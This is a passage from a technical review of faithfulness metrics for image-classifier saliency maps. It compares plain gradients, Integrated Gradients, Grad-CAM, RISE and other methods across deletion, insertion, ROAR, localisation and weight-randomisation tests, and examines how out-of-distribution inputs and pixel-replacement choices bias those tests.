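Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, scored nine methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using three convolutional networks (ResNet50, ConvNeXt and VGG16) and one transformer (ViT). They used the same replacement values as Petsiuk and colleagues. Their faithfulness score is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. This gives a single ranking even when the two tests disagree, as they often do on images unlike the training data.

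Grad-SHAP is closely related to Integrated Gradients but samples random points between the reference and the image. Grad-CAM++ refines Grad-CAM. Smooth Pixel Mask searches for the most useful 10% of each image. Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA) adds noise to the image to find which parts the prediction doesn't need. NEMt and Ra-NEM each train a second network to produce the map.

| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | ViT | Average |
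|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 | 0.494 |
| IBA | 0.531 | 0.311 | 0.522 | not run | 0.455 |
| NEMt | 0.505 | 0.440 | 0.304 | 0.443 | 0.423 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 | 0.422 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.321 | 0.502 | 0.254 | 0.390 |
| Smooth Pixel Mask | 0.436 | 0.251 | 0.474 | 0.384 | 0.386 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 | 0.374 |
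| Grad-SHAP | 0.389 | 0.311 | 0.310 | 0.362 | 0.343 |
| Plain gradient | 0.396 | 0.158 | 0.296 | 0.325 | 0.294 |

The plain gradient has the lowest average, but it isn't last on every network. It nearly ties with Integrated Gradients on ResNet50 and beats Grad-CAM++ on ViT. Without ConvNeXt, the plain gradient would still have the lowest average, but its gap to Grad-SHAP would shrink from 0.049 to 0.015.

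The linear analysis predicts some of this, because zero replacement favours Integrated Gradients over the plain gradient. It can't be the whole explanation, since the two methods have such close scores on ResNet50 and VGG16. Methods with smooth maps, such as RISE and Grad-CAM++, do best on those two networks. Møller and colleagues suggest that spatially coherent maps suit these networks but can be a disadvantage on ViT and ConvNeXt, which process images in patches.

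Ra-NEM comes first partly because it was trained on the metric. During training, the second network ranks an image's pixels. The procedure keeps the top $k$ pixels for a randomly chosen $k$, replaces the rest with zeros, blur or noise, and adjusts the second network to raise the probability the classifier assigns to its original prediction. The test also uses zeros and blur as replacements. Training on the metric didn't guarantee a win, since Ra-NEM came fifth on VGG16. The plain gradient would still come last if Ra-NEM were left out of the comparison.

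Møller and colleagues also used a metric from Yeh and colleagues to measure how much each map changes with a little noise in the image, testing 100 of the photographs. Lower scores are better. The plain gradient averaged 1.332, second worst after Grad-SHAP at 1.350, while Ra-NEM averaged 0.152. ConvNeXt again accounts for the plain gradient's poor average. The plain gradient scored 2.667 on that network but between 0.85 and 0.92 on the other three, where it changed less than both Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP. A low score isn't evidence of faithfulness, because a map that didn't depend on the image at all would score a perfect zero.

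### Removing pixels and retraining the model

In a deletion test, the output may fall because the test removed something the model needed or because the model is reacting to a strange-looking image, and it is hard to tell which. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed how large the second effect can be. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images with the same damage reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify the images was still there.

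Their test, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), therefore trains a new network at each stage:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the modified training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the modified test images. Lower accuracy means a better map.

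Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each condition on ImageNet, Food-101 (food) and Birdsnap (birds). They included two controls that ignore the model: a random ranking and a Sobel filter, a standard edge detector. The table gives the accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels.

| Ranking used for removal | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 76.68% | 84.54% | 66.65% |
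| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% | 80.87% | 60.30% |
| Plain gradient, signed | 66.75% | 78.36% | 56.08% |
| Sobel filter | 65.94% | 69.58% | 44.33% |
| Random | 63.53% | 68.37% | 38.12% |
| SquareGrad | 11.09% | 8.34% | 12.40% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% | 15.69% | 9.23% |

By this measure, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients are both worse than choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad did even worse on Birdsnap, where removing the 90% of pixels it ranked highest left accuracy at 65.02%, barely below the accuracy on intact images.

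Much of this result probably comes from ranking pixels by the signed gradient, as the table does. Removing the top 90% then leaves the 10% of pixels with the most negative derivatives, and the output can be very sensitive to those. Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse test, which keeps the highest-ranked pixels and removes the others. On ImageNet, retrained networks reached 67.63% accuracy with only the most positive 10% of pixels, 66.75% with only the most negative 10%, and about 63.6% with a random 10%. Both ends of the ranking were therefore more useful than a random sample, but a map scores well on ROAR only if its lowest-ranked pixels are useless.

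When Hooker and colleagues squared the gradient, it performed slightly better than random removal on ROAR, though by a much smaller margin than SquareGrad or VarGrad. Squaring ranks the pixels in the same order as taking the absolute value, so the common summary that gradients are "worse than random" on ROAR applies to the signed gradient, not the absolute one.

### Scattered pixels and solid blocks

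ROAR also gives lower scores to maps whose top pixels are scattered, as a plain gradient's usually are. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph resemble each other, so a network can often fill in scattered missing pixels from those nearby, but it can't fill in a large solid hole this way.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, measured this on CUB-200, another bird dataset, using two removal schemes that don't depend on the model. Retraining gave 62% accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels at random, but only 5% after removing a single random rectangle of the same area. A difference that large could easily hide real differences between explanation methods.

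When they blurred attribution maps before running ROAR, the average ROAR result improved in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, nine maps and three removal levels. Blurring uses neither the model nor the image, so it can't add information about what the model does. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where smoothing one method's maps brought its ROAR result level with those of two methods that had been slightly ahead.

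This bias may also explain some of the success of SquareGrad and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread more widely over the image. Finding the object is useful if the network relies on it, but removing it in one piece improves a method's ROAR score further.

### The retrained model is a different model

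ROAR judges maps from one network by how well another can be trained once the highlighted pixels are removed. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't fall, either those pixels were useless or the remaining pixels carried the same information.

The second possibility can make a correct explanation look bad. Suppose a table has two identical columns, A and B, and a model uses only A. The correct map gives all the credit to A. If we remove A and retrain, the new model uses B and loses no accuracy, so after this first removal the correct map scores no better than one that names an irrelevant column. Hooker and colleagues recommend measuring at several removal levels, because accuracy should fall sharply once every copy of the information is gone. This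 helps detect redundancy but doesn't reveal which copy the original model used.

A map can also score well on ROAR while revealing nothing about the model. Song and colleagues give an example with two independent coin flips, where the label is the result of the first. Different models might rely on different flips, and an accurate map would mark whichever flip its model used. A rule that always marks the first flip, regardless of the model, gets the best possible ROAR score, because no retrained model can beat guessing without that flip. *GANMEX* (2020) makes the same objection more generally, describing ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the dataset's key features.

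Retraining does, however, correct for accuracy drops that occur even when the removed features carry no information. Hooker and colleagues built an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and removed them in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 useless ones. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, it didn't fall until all 12 useless features were gone. ROAR is therefore better than ordinary deletion at measuring how much information a removal destroys, but worse at showing what a particular trained model uses.

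### When large gradients mark useful pixels

ROAR compares a map's top pixels with a random selection. A more direct comparison is between the map's own top and bottom pixels. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021), call this DiffROAR. They rank pixels by absolute gradient, which avoids the problem with signs, and train one new network on images that keep only the top $k$ percent and another on images that keep only the bottom $k$ percent:

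$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy with the top } k\% - \text{accuracy with the bottom } k\%$$

A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest.

The results depended on the network and the data. For small fully connected networks, the score was positive at every level below 100% on SVHN (house numbers), but mostly no better than random on Fashion MNIST (clothing pictures). For ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever $k$ was below 40%. The absolute gradient did worse here than in ROAR, where it slightly beat random removal. The tests don't strictly contradict each other, since they use different datasets and comparisons, but together they offer little support for using large gradients to identify useful pixels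 in an ordinary image network.

Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist adversarial examples by training on them, raised the scores. Shah and colleagues found positive scores for adversarially trained fully connected networks at every level below 100%, and the adversarially trained ResNets also did reasonably well. Training against larger attacks raised the scores further. On SVHN with $k = 10$, the adversarially trained networks scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher than the standard one.

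These experiments have the same weakness as ROAR, because they measure what a new network can learn from the pixels. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset, BlockMNIST, where they knew which pixels mattered. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other always contains the same uninformative square pattern. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

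Standard networks classified these images with 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square pattern almost never changed a prediction. Yet their gradients highlighted both the pattern and the digit. The gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit, as did those of standard networks when the digit was always at the top. Shah and colleagues call the problem *feature leakage*, meaning that the gradient for one image also highlights places where the useful features appear in other images.

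They prove that this can happen in a simplified setting. Divide the input into $d$ blocks, and put a signal that reveals the class in one block chosen at random from the first $d/2$. The other blocks contain only slight noise. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, they show that there is a classifier with the largest possible safety margin whose gradient has these sizes:

$$\|\nabla_j L\| = \begin{cases} c > 0 & \text{for every block } j \le d/2 \\ 0 & \text{for every block } j > d/2 \end{cases}$$

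where $L$ is the loss. The gradient correctly excludes the blocks that never contain a signal, but it gives no hint about which of the others contains it in this image.

This is correct as an answer about sensitivity, because a signal could appear in any of the first $d/2$ blocks and the output would respond to it. The gradient is wrong only as an explanation of what produced this particular prediction. In the noiseless version, gradient-times-input solves the problem, because every block without the signal is zero and so gets a score of zero. The problem is harder to fix in BlockMNIST, because its uninformative block contains a pattern.

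### Pointing to the right part of the image

Localisation tests check whether a map highlights the object that the network predicts. The simplest version compares the map with a hand-drawn box around the object, so it penalises a map that correctly shows a network relying on the surroundings.

An alternative called the grid pointing game joins several photographs of different classes into one image. Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), used two-by-two grids, made only from photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. For each class, the score is the share of the map's positive values that fall in the correct photograph:

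$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} \sum_{p \in x_j} A^+(p)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the photograph of that class, and $A^+(p)$ is the map's value at pixel $p$ if that value is positive and zero otherwise. A map spread evenly over the grid scores 0.25.

On VGG11 and ResNet18, pixel-level gradient maps did little better than that. Positive values were nearly as likely to fall outside the correct photograph as inside it. Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input also did badly.

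But a low score doesn't prove that the gradient is wrong. The test assumes that the other three photographs contain no evidence for the class, but the network processes the whole grid and pools the results, so any of them can affect the class score. In one grid with two breeds of dog, features of one dog raised the score for the other breed. The gradient also scores lower because it responds to changes that would create evidence for the class in another photograph, much as it does with the empty blocks in feature leakage.

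To remove the doubt about what the network uses, Rao and colleagues built a version called DiFull, which processes each photograph separately and gives it its own classifier, so the other photographs can't affect the score. The plain gradient's localisation was nearly perfect, which was inevitable because the derivative with respect to a disconnected input is exactly zero. When the same class appeared in two corners, Grad-CAM highlighted both, although only one could affect the score. DiFull can therefore expose a definite mistake, but it can't show whether a map ranks the pixels correctly *within* a photograph.

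The usual comparison with Grad-CAM is also uneven. Grad-CAM normally explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, while a pixel-level gradient passes through every layer. When Rao and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input at that last layer too, both localised about as well as Grad-CAM. Heavy blurring also helped pixel-level Integrated Gradients, which then beat Grad-CAM on VGG11. A poor localisation score can therefore reflect a map's fine grain as much as a failure to find the evidence.

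### Randomising the model's weights

If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and comparing the maps before and after. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which leave no real pattern to learn, so the networks had to memorise their training images.

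The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backprop, which produces much cleaner pictures, hardly changed when the weights were randomized. Neither did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM maps together. Some of these clean pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, which needs no trained model.

The signed values of Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input stopped correlating with the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but an outline of the object remained visible. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the outline to the multiplication by the input. Even if the gradient is pure noise, its product with an image still looks like the image, especially when the background is zero, as it is for handwritten digits. The plain gradient isn't multiplied by the input, so for a random linear model it looks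 like white noise.

Even a map of random numbers would pass this test if the numbers depended on the model's weights. The test can identify methods that ignore the model but can't show that a method describes the model correctly.

The comparison may also favour noisy maps. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that unrelated noise patterns score low on the usual similarity measures, so a noisy map can appear more sensitive to the weights than it is. When they reduced the noise by averaging maps over 50 slightly altered copies of each image, the gradient maps before and after randomisation became more alike. But the largest gap in similarity between methods narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, so noise explains at most part of the original result.

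Hedström and colleagues also designed a test that measures how much more disordered a map becomes after the weights are randomised, rather than comparing the two maps directly. Every method's maps changed to some degree. The test ranked Guided Backprop above the plain gradient, although no method was best on every network and dataset. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reported a similar result, with both the plain gradient and Guided Backprop passing on specially built tasks, such as images containing several objects of which only one determined the label.

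Møller and colleagues also included a weight-randomisation check in their benchmark, which a method passes if the rank correlation between its maps before and after randomisation is near zero. The average correlation was 0.075 for the plain gradient, 0.016 for Integrated Gradients and −0.017 for RISE. On those networks, the check gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to the methods that beat it on insertion and deletion.

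## Do gradient maps win by pushing images outside the training data?

Pushing images outside the training data partly explains why gradient maps win, but only in tests that replace pixels. Blacking out dots all over a photograph produces an image unlike anything in the training data, and that alone can ruin a network's prediction. In one control experiment, randomly scattered pixels got almost as good a deletion score as the plain gradient. But this can't explain why the plain gradient ranked near the top in OpenXAI and EvalAttAI, because those benchmarks make small changes that leave the original values mostly in place. On image deletion tests, the plain gradient often doesn't get the best score.

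### How a deletion test could reward scatter

The suspicion runs as follows:

1. Derivatives often differ sharply between neighbouring pixels, so the top-ranked pixels in a plain gradient map are dots spread over the image.
2. Setting those dots to black covers the photograph in fine-grained noise.
3. The training images contain nothing like this noise, so training gave the network no reason to handle it sensibly.
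4. The noise disrupts the network's internal activations, and the probability of the original class falls.
5. The test counts the fall as proof that the dots mattered.

A smooth map can't produce the same scattered pattern. Each cell of a Grad-CAM map for ResNet50 covers about 32 × 32 pixels, or 2% of a 224 × 224 image. Blacking out one such square creates 128 places where a black pixel meets an original one, while blacking out 1,024 pixels scattered so that no two touch creates 4,096. A large black square is also unlike the training images, but in a different way. A smooth map also gives neighbouring pixels nearly equal scores, so it can't pick out the pixel in a neighbourhood that the network is most sensitive to.

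The scattered dots also resemble an adversarial example. Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, point out that most modern networks are piecewise linear. Let $M$ be the gap between the score of the predicted class and that of the runner-up. If the image and its nearest adversarial example lie on the same linear piece, the smallest change that closes the gap is

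$$\delta = -\frac{M}{\|\nabla M\|^2}\, \nabla M$$

The attack therefore changes each pixel in proportion to the gradient of $M$ at that pixel. An ordinary saliency map uses the gradient of one class score, whereas $M$ is the gap between two, so the map's top pixels may not exactly match the attack's.

Deletion is a much weaker attack than an adversarial perturbation, because it sets every deleted pixel to the same replacement value instead of changing each one in the most harmful direction. Suppose 1,024 pixels have equally large derivatives and their values change by equally large amounts. If every change lowers the score, the total effect is 1,024 times that of one pixel. If the changes raise or lower the score at random, the total is typically only $\sqrt{1024} = 32$ times that of one pixel. Ranking pixels by signed gradient comes closer to a real attack when the replacement is black,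 since darkening a pixel with a positive derivative lowers the score. Ranking by absolute gradient mixes both signs, so the adversarial explanation fits it less well.

### What blurring does to the scores

Elliott and colleagues turned adversarial perturbations into attribution maps by scoring each pixel by how much the attack changed it. They made one version with an ordinary attack and another with a "perceptual" attack, which is also penalized for disturbing the network's intermediate activations. They then blurred the maps by different amounts. The table gives the results for a VGG-19 network on ImageNet photographs. Deletion replaced pixels with mid-grey, and insertion started from a blurred image.

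| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual attack, no blur | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Perceptual attack, blur width 1 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| Perceptual attack, blur width 5 | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| Ordinary attack, no blur | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary attack, blur width 2.5 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Plain gradient | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| RISE | 0.12 | 0.65 |
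| Difference between the image and a blurred copy | 0.14 | 0.59 |

Blurring worsened deletion scores and improved insertion scores for both attacks. The unblurred ordinary attack also fits the suspicion well, because it slightly beat Grad-CAM and RISE on deletion but had the worst insertion score of any map compared.

Two other results in the table count against the suspicion. The perceptual penalty is meant to stop the attack from exploiting the network's fragility. If good deletion scores came mainly from exploiting that fragility, the penalty should have made the score worse, but the score improved from 0.10 to 0.07. The plain gradient, whose top pixels should resemble the ordinary attack's, also did badly on deletion, so scatter clearly isn't enough for a good score.

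The last row shows a different problem. The plain gradient scored worse on both tests than a map that highlights the image's edges and texture without using the network.

### The trade-off between insertion and deletion

Novello and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the trade-off. Deletion starts from the intact image, so a map scores well if it pinpoints a few critical regions whose removal makes the output drop immediately. Insertion starts from a blank image, where a more spread-out map helps by restoring useful context along with the main evidence.

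They tested this with HSIC, their own attribution method, which divides the image into a grid, blanks out random combinations of cells and measures how strongly the output depends on each cell. On MobileNetV2, refining the grid from 6 × 6 to 10 × 10 improved the deletion score from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened the insertion score from 0.402 to 0.340. Even the 10 × 10 grid has cells about 22 pixels wide, so none of these maps highlights scattered single pixels. The trade-off can therefore arise without pixel-level noise, so the blurring results are weaker evidence for the suspicion than they first appear.

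The same trade-off shows up when we compare the plain gradient with RISE, whose maps are very smooth. These are the scores from the benchmark by Novello and colleagues:

| | ResNet50 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, plain gradient | 0.158 | 0.120 | 0.091 | 0.113 |
| Deletion, RISE | 0.114 | 0.106 | 0.113 | 0.115 |
| Insertion, plain gradient | 0.357 | 0.286 | 0.224 | 0.246 |
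| Insertion, RISE | 0.554 | 0.485 | 0.439 | 0.443 |

On insertion, RISE leads by about 0.2 on every network. On deletion, it leads on two networks, ties on MobileNetV2 and loses on EfficientNet. Anyone who reported only deletion would have a much better opinion of the plain gradient. (EvalAttAI's authors saw a similar conflict, with Grad-CAM near opposite ends of their deletion and insertion rankings.)

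### Where the fine grain comes from

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) trace much of the speckle in gradient maps to the network's architecture. They used a Fourier transform to separate slow variations across each map (low frequencies) from rapid ones between nearby pixels (high frequencies). Gradient-based maps had more high-frequency content than maps from methods that only query the model.

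*Max-pooling* is a major source of checkerboard-like patterns in gradient maps. It shrinks an internal feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small window. If a gradient of 1 reaches a 2 × 2 window on the way back to the input, max-pooling sends all of it to the position that held the largest value, so the four positions receive 1, 0, 0 and 0. Average-pooling would give each of them ¼. Repeating the max-pooling pattern across a feature map produces something like a checkerboard.

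Muzellec and colleagues found a similar jump in high frequencies in an untrained ResNet50, so it can arise without training. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling reduced the jump. In VGG16, setting the max-pooling *stride* to one, so that the window moves one position at a time and the feature map doesn't shrink, also reduced the high frequencies.

The derivative is correct, though they call this content an artefact. Tiny changes to the three losing positions in the window have no effect on the output. A larger change can make one of them the winner, and then the original gradient no longer predicts the effect well.

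Their evidence that the high frequencies carry little information comes from the Taylor approximation. A gradient without its high frequencies predicted the output for a perturbed image about as well as the full gradient did, and far better than a shuffled or all-zero gradient. How far this generalises depends on the perturbation. The high-frequency part of a gradient contributes nothing to the predicted effect of a smooth change, because its positive and negative values cancel, but it can matter a lot for a scattered one. So the parts of the gradient that look like noise when a whole region is dimmed could still help to choose which dots to delete.

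### Filtering the gradient

FORGrad, the method Muzellec and colleagues propose, removes all frequencies above a cut-off before computing the map. They chose the cut-off separately for each network and method, using 1,280 ImageNet images, and tested it on 1,280 others. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score before and after filtering, so higher is better.

| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
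|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.16 → 0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| RISE, for comparison (no filtering) | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

Filtering raised the plain gradient's score a lot on ResNet50 and almost not at all on ViT, a transformer without max-pooling, which fits the architectural explanation. Integrated Gradients got worse on ConvNeXt, although Muzellec and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. They also chose the cut-off to maximise the same score they report, so the gains show that filtering helps on this metric but are not independent evidence that the filtered maps are more faithful to the model.

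The combined score hides an important difference between insertion and deletion. Muzellec and colleagues reported the two tests separately for another run on ResNet50, with random noise as the replacement. Filtering raised the plain gradient's insertion score from 0.27 to 0.37 but slightly worsened its deletion score, from 0.08 to 0.09. Deletion also got worse for four of the six other gradient-based methods. So the improvement comes from insertion, while removing the fine grain makes deletion slightly worse, as blurring did for Elliott and colleagues.

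However, a loss of 0.01 is small. If the plain gradient's deletion score came mainly from high-frequency noise, we would expect filtering to worsen it more, unless the filtered map also highlighted better regions, which offset the loss. RISE also scored 0.07 in this run, slightly better than the unfiltered gradient, so a smooth map can do well on deletion even when the deleted pixels are replaced with noise.

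### Randomly scattered pixels as a control

Muzellec and colleagues also tested this suspicion more directly with a control that used 1,000 random maps, each with one smooth blob at a random position. They made a second set by scattering each blob's pixels across the image, which kept the same values but produced much more high-frequency content. Neither set uses any information about the network.

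| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | μFidelity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.127 | 0.316 | 0.390 |
| Random, scattered | 0.138 | 0.179 | 0.310 |
| Random, smooth blob | 0.205 | 0.187 | 0.140 |

On deletion, the plain gradient beats a random blob by 0.078 and random scatter beats it by 0.067, so scattering pixels with no knowledge of the model gets about 86% of the gradient's advantage. On insertion, however, the gradient scores 0.316 and both random maps score below 0.19, so the gradient must contain information about which pixels the network uses.

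Muzellec and colleagues conclude that the combined score shows no apparent bias towards either kind of map. That seems to understate the bias of its deletion half, which strongly favours scattered maps.

The retraining results from Hooker and colleagues also suggest that removing scattered pixels hurts performance mostly because the altered images are unfamiliar to the network. A retrained network could still classify most images with a random 90% of their pixels replaced.

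The control is imperfect because a random blob often misses the object and leaves it intact until late in the test, while scattered dots nearly always hit part of it. Some of the gap between the two random maps may therefore come from the location of the pixels rather than how fine-grained the pattern is.

The μFidelity column is harder to understand. If the metric replaces random subsets of pixels that are all the same size, a randomly scattered map should have an average correlation of about zero, not 0.310. Subsets of varying size could produce a positive correlation, because larger subsets tend to have both larger summed scores and larger effects, but this is only a guess. Random maps that score this high make the plain gradient's 0.390 hard to interpret. The μFidelity comparison by Novello and colleagues, where the plain gradient came first on MobileNetV2, doesn't include a random map,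 so we can't check whether it has the same problem.

### How far outside the training data?

Picard and colleagues measured how unfamiliar the test images are at each step. They fed an altered image $x'$ into the network and compared its internal activations $h(x')$ with those of the training images $x_j$. The distance to the nearest one is the out-of-distribution score:

$$\mathrm{OOD}(x') = \min_j \big\| h(x') - h(x_j) \big\|$$

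A large distance means the network's internal response to the image is unlike its response to any training image. This distance is more relevant than one between raw pixels, since two images can differ in many pixels and still produce similar internal responses.

They found that about 80% of the insertion score accrues on images with high out-of-distribution scores. About 80% of the deletion score accrues over a small number of early steps, when the images are still fairly close to the training data. Novello and colleagues had argued for deletion for the same reason, since it starts from the real photograph, whereas insertion starts from a black image.

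This does not refute the suspicion, even though deletion is the test that seems to favour scatter. The deletion score is the area under the probability curve, so most of it comes from steps where the probability is still high. In the toy example from the start, the probabilities were 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0, and the first two of the four steps contribute 89% of the area. They would contribute the same share whether the first step removed the object or just covered it in confusing noise. To test the suspicion, we would need to know how unfamiliar the images are when the probability *falls*, which the share of the area does not measure.

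The main comparison also averages over attribution methods, so it doesn't show whether a plain gradient produces stranger images than Grad-CAM after removing the same number of pixels. A nearest-neighbour score can miss adversarial changes. If an attack makes a network confidently mistake a dog for a cat, the altered image may have activations close to those of real cats and so appear familiar.

Picard and colleagues make a more damaging suggestion about insertion, that it favours whichever maps make the image resemble the training data fastest. A smooth map restores whole patches of the photograph, which are probably closer to the training images than isolated pixels on a blank background. If so, unfamiliar images would help gradient maps on deletion, where a low output is good, and hurt them on insertion, where it is bad. Some of RISE's large lead on insertion could then be an artefact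 too. But the random maps give this idea little support, because the smooth blob beat the scattered pixels on insertion by only 0.008. Smoothness seems to improve insertion scores mainly when the map also highlights the right place.

A high insertion score can also be misleading for other reasons. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) reports that maps optimised directly for these tests can draw high confidence from black inputs with no content. Their scores also stayed high after the internal features that had supported the original prediction were disabled.

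Picking a better replacement value doesn't easily solve the problem. Of the 11 values Picard and colleagues tried, those that removed more information from the image also tended to push it further from the training data.

### Why unfamiliar inputs are a problem

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the usual argument against testing on unfamiliar inputs is incomplete. Hooker and colleagues had worried that a fall in performance could come from lost information or strange inputs. Hase and colleagues reply that, for one trained model, the cause isn't ambiguous, because replacing certain features changed that model's output. Asking what would have happened if the training data had included such inputs is asking about a different model.

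Their own objection is that people who are told a feature was important assume this reflects what the model learned from data. But training doesn't determine how a model behaves on inputs unlike its training data, so its behaviour there depends more on accidents such as the random starting weights. They call an explanation affected by such accidents *socially misaligned*, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg.

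Their example is a language model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, a test replaces it with a special mask symbol, giving

$$\text{importance} = f(\text{word}) - f(\text{mask})$$

The mask never appears in the sentiment training data, so nothing in that data determines $f(\text{mask})$. Yet it affects the importance of every word.

As a remedy, Hase and colleagues trained text classifiers on ordinary inputs together with copies that had most of their words removed, so that the test inputs would be familiar. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average, and good explanation scores became harder to get. On BoolQ, a question-answering dataset, they used a random search that tries many subsets of words and keeps the best one. Removing the words it found lowered a standard model's confidence by 55.8 points, compared with 31.6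 points for the retrained models. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make these metrics easier to optimise, because a subset that sends the confidence to 0 or 1 is easier to find.

This is good evidence that unfamiliar inputs can inflate perturbation scores, but the plain gradient didn't benefit and did much worse than the other methods in these experiments. A search that queries the model on altered inputs can find and exploit the model's odd behaviour on them, while a gradient computed at the original input doesn't directly measure that behaviour.

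If blacking out scattered pixels makes a network's output collapse, the gradient map that selected them has correctly identified pixels whose replacement ruins this network's prediction. But the collapse may not reflect anything the network learned about dogs or cars.

### Controls that would separate noise from evidence

A better control than random scatter would keep the gradient map's scores in roughly the same places and change only their texture. One way is to divide the map into small blocks, say 16 × 16 pixels, and make two copies, shuffling the values within each block in the first and replacing them with the block's average in the second. Both copies have the same total score in every block, but the first is speckled and the second is smooth.

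If the shuffled copy gets a much better deletion score than the averaged one, scattering the removed pixels improves the score by itself. If the original map beats the shuffled copy, the gradient's ranking of individual pixels matters too. The averaged copy may still remove blocks in a different order, so the test should ideally fix how many pixels each map removes from each block at every step.

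A second control would shift the whole map sideways and wrap it around at the edge. The shifted map would have exactly the same strength at every frequency but mark the wrong places. If it scored as well as the original, the score would come from texture alone. A poor score would be harder to interpret, because objects in photographs tend to be near the centre and the shift would move the dots away from them.

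Neither control shows whether an individual pixel matters because it carries evidence or because the network is fragile there. Testing that requires more natural-looking replacements for the deleted pixels. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) uses heavily blurred pixels to reduce adversarial effects, but blurring still shifts the image away from the training data (*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, 2026). The ROAD metric fills in removed pixels by blending them with their surroundings and adding a little noise. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) adopts this procedure to avoid artefacts.

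Blending can easily overcorrect, because filling in an isolated pixel from its neighbours nearly restores the original. A plain gradient map could then score badly because the test had restored the evidence it was meant to remove, much as scattered maps score badly on ROAR. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) avoids this by replacing a region with the same region from a paired source image, which keeps the replacement realistic without estimating it from the surrounding pixels. This requires a matching source image, which ordinary photographs don't have.

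## How far do the replacement value and other settings decide the ranking?

On an image deletion test, the replacement value alone can decide which method ranks first. The sign of the gradient and the size of the patches can matter about as much. The number of steps can change every score without changing the ranking. Some gaps between methods are wide enough that none of these settings reverses them, but the plain gradient often scores close to the methods ranked next to it.

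### Eleven ways to remove a pixel

Picard and colleagues ran the deletion test with more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet50, changing only the replacement. They tried 11 kinds, in four groups:

| Group | What takes the place of a removed pixel |
|---|---|
| Noise | Random values, either uniform between 0 and 1 or normal with mean 0 and variance 1 |
| Single colour | Zero, the dataset's mean colour, its median colour, or a random colour |
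| Local | The photograph's own mean colour, or its pixels shuffled nearby or across the whole image |
| Spectral | A version of the photograph with either the strengths or the phases of its frequencies scrambled |

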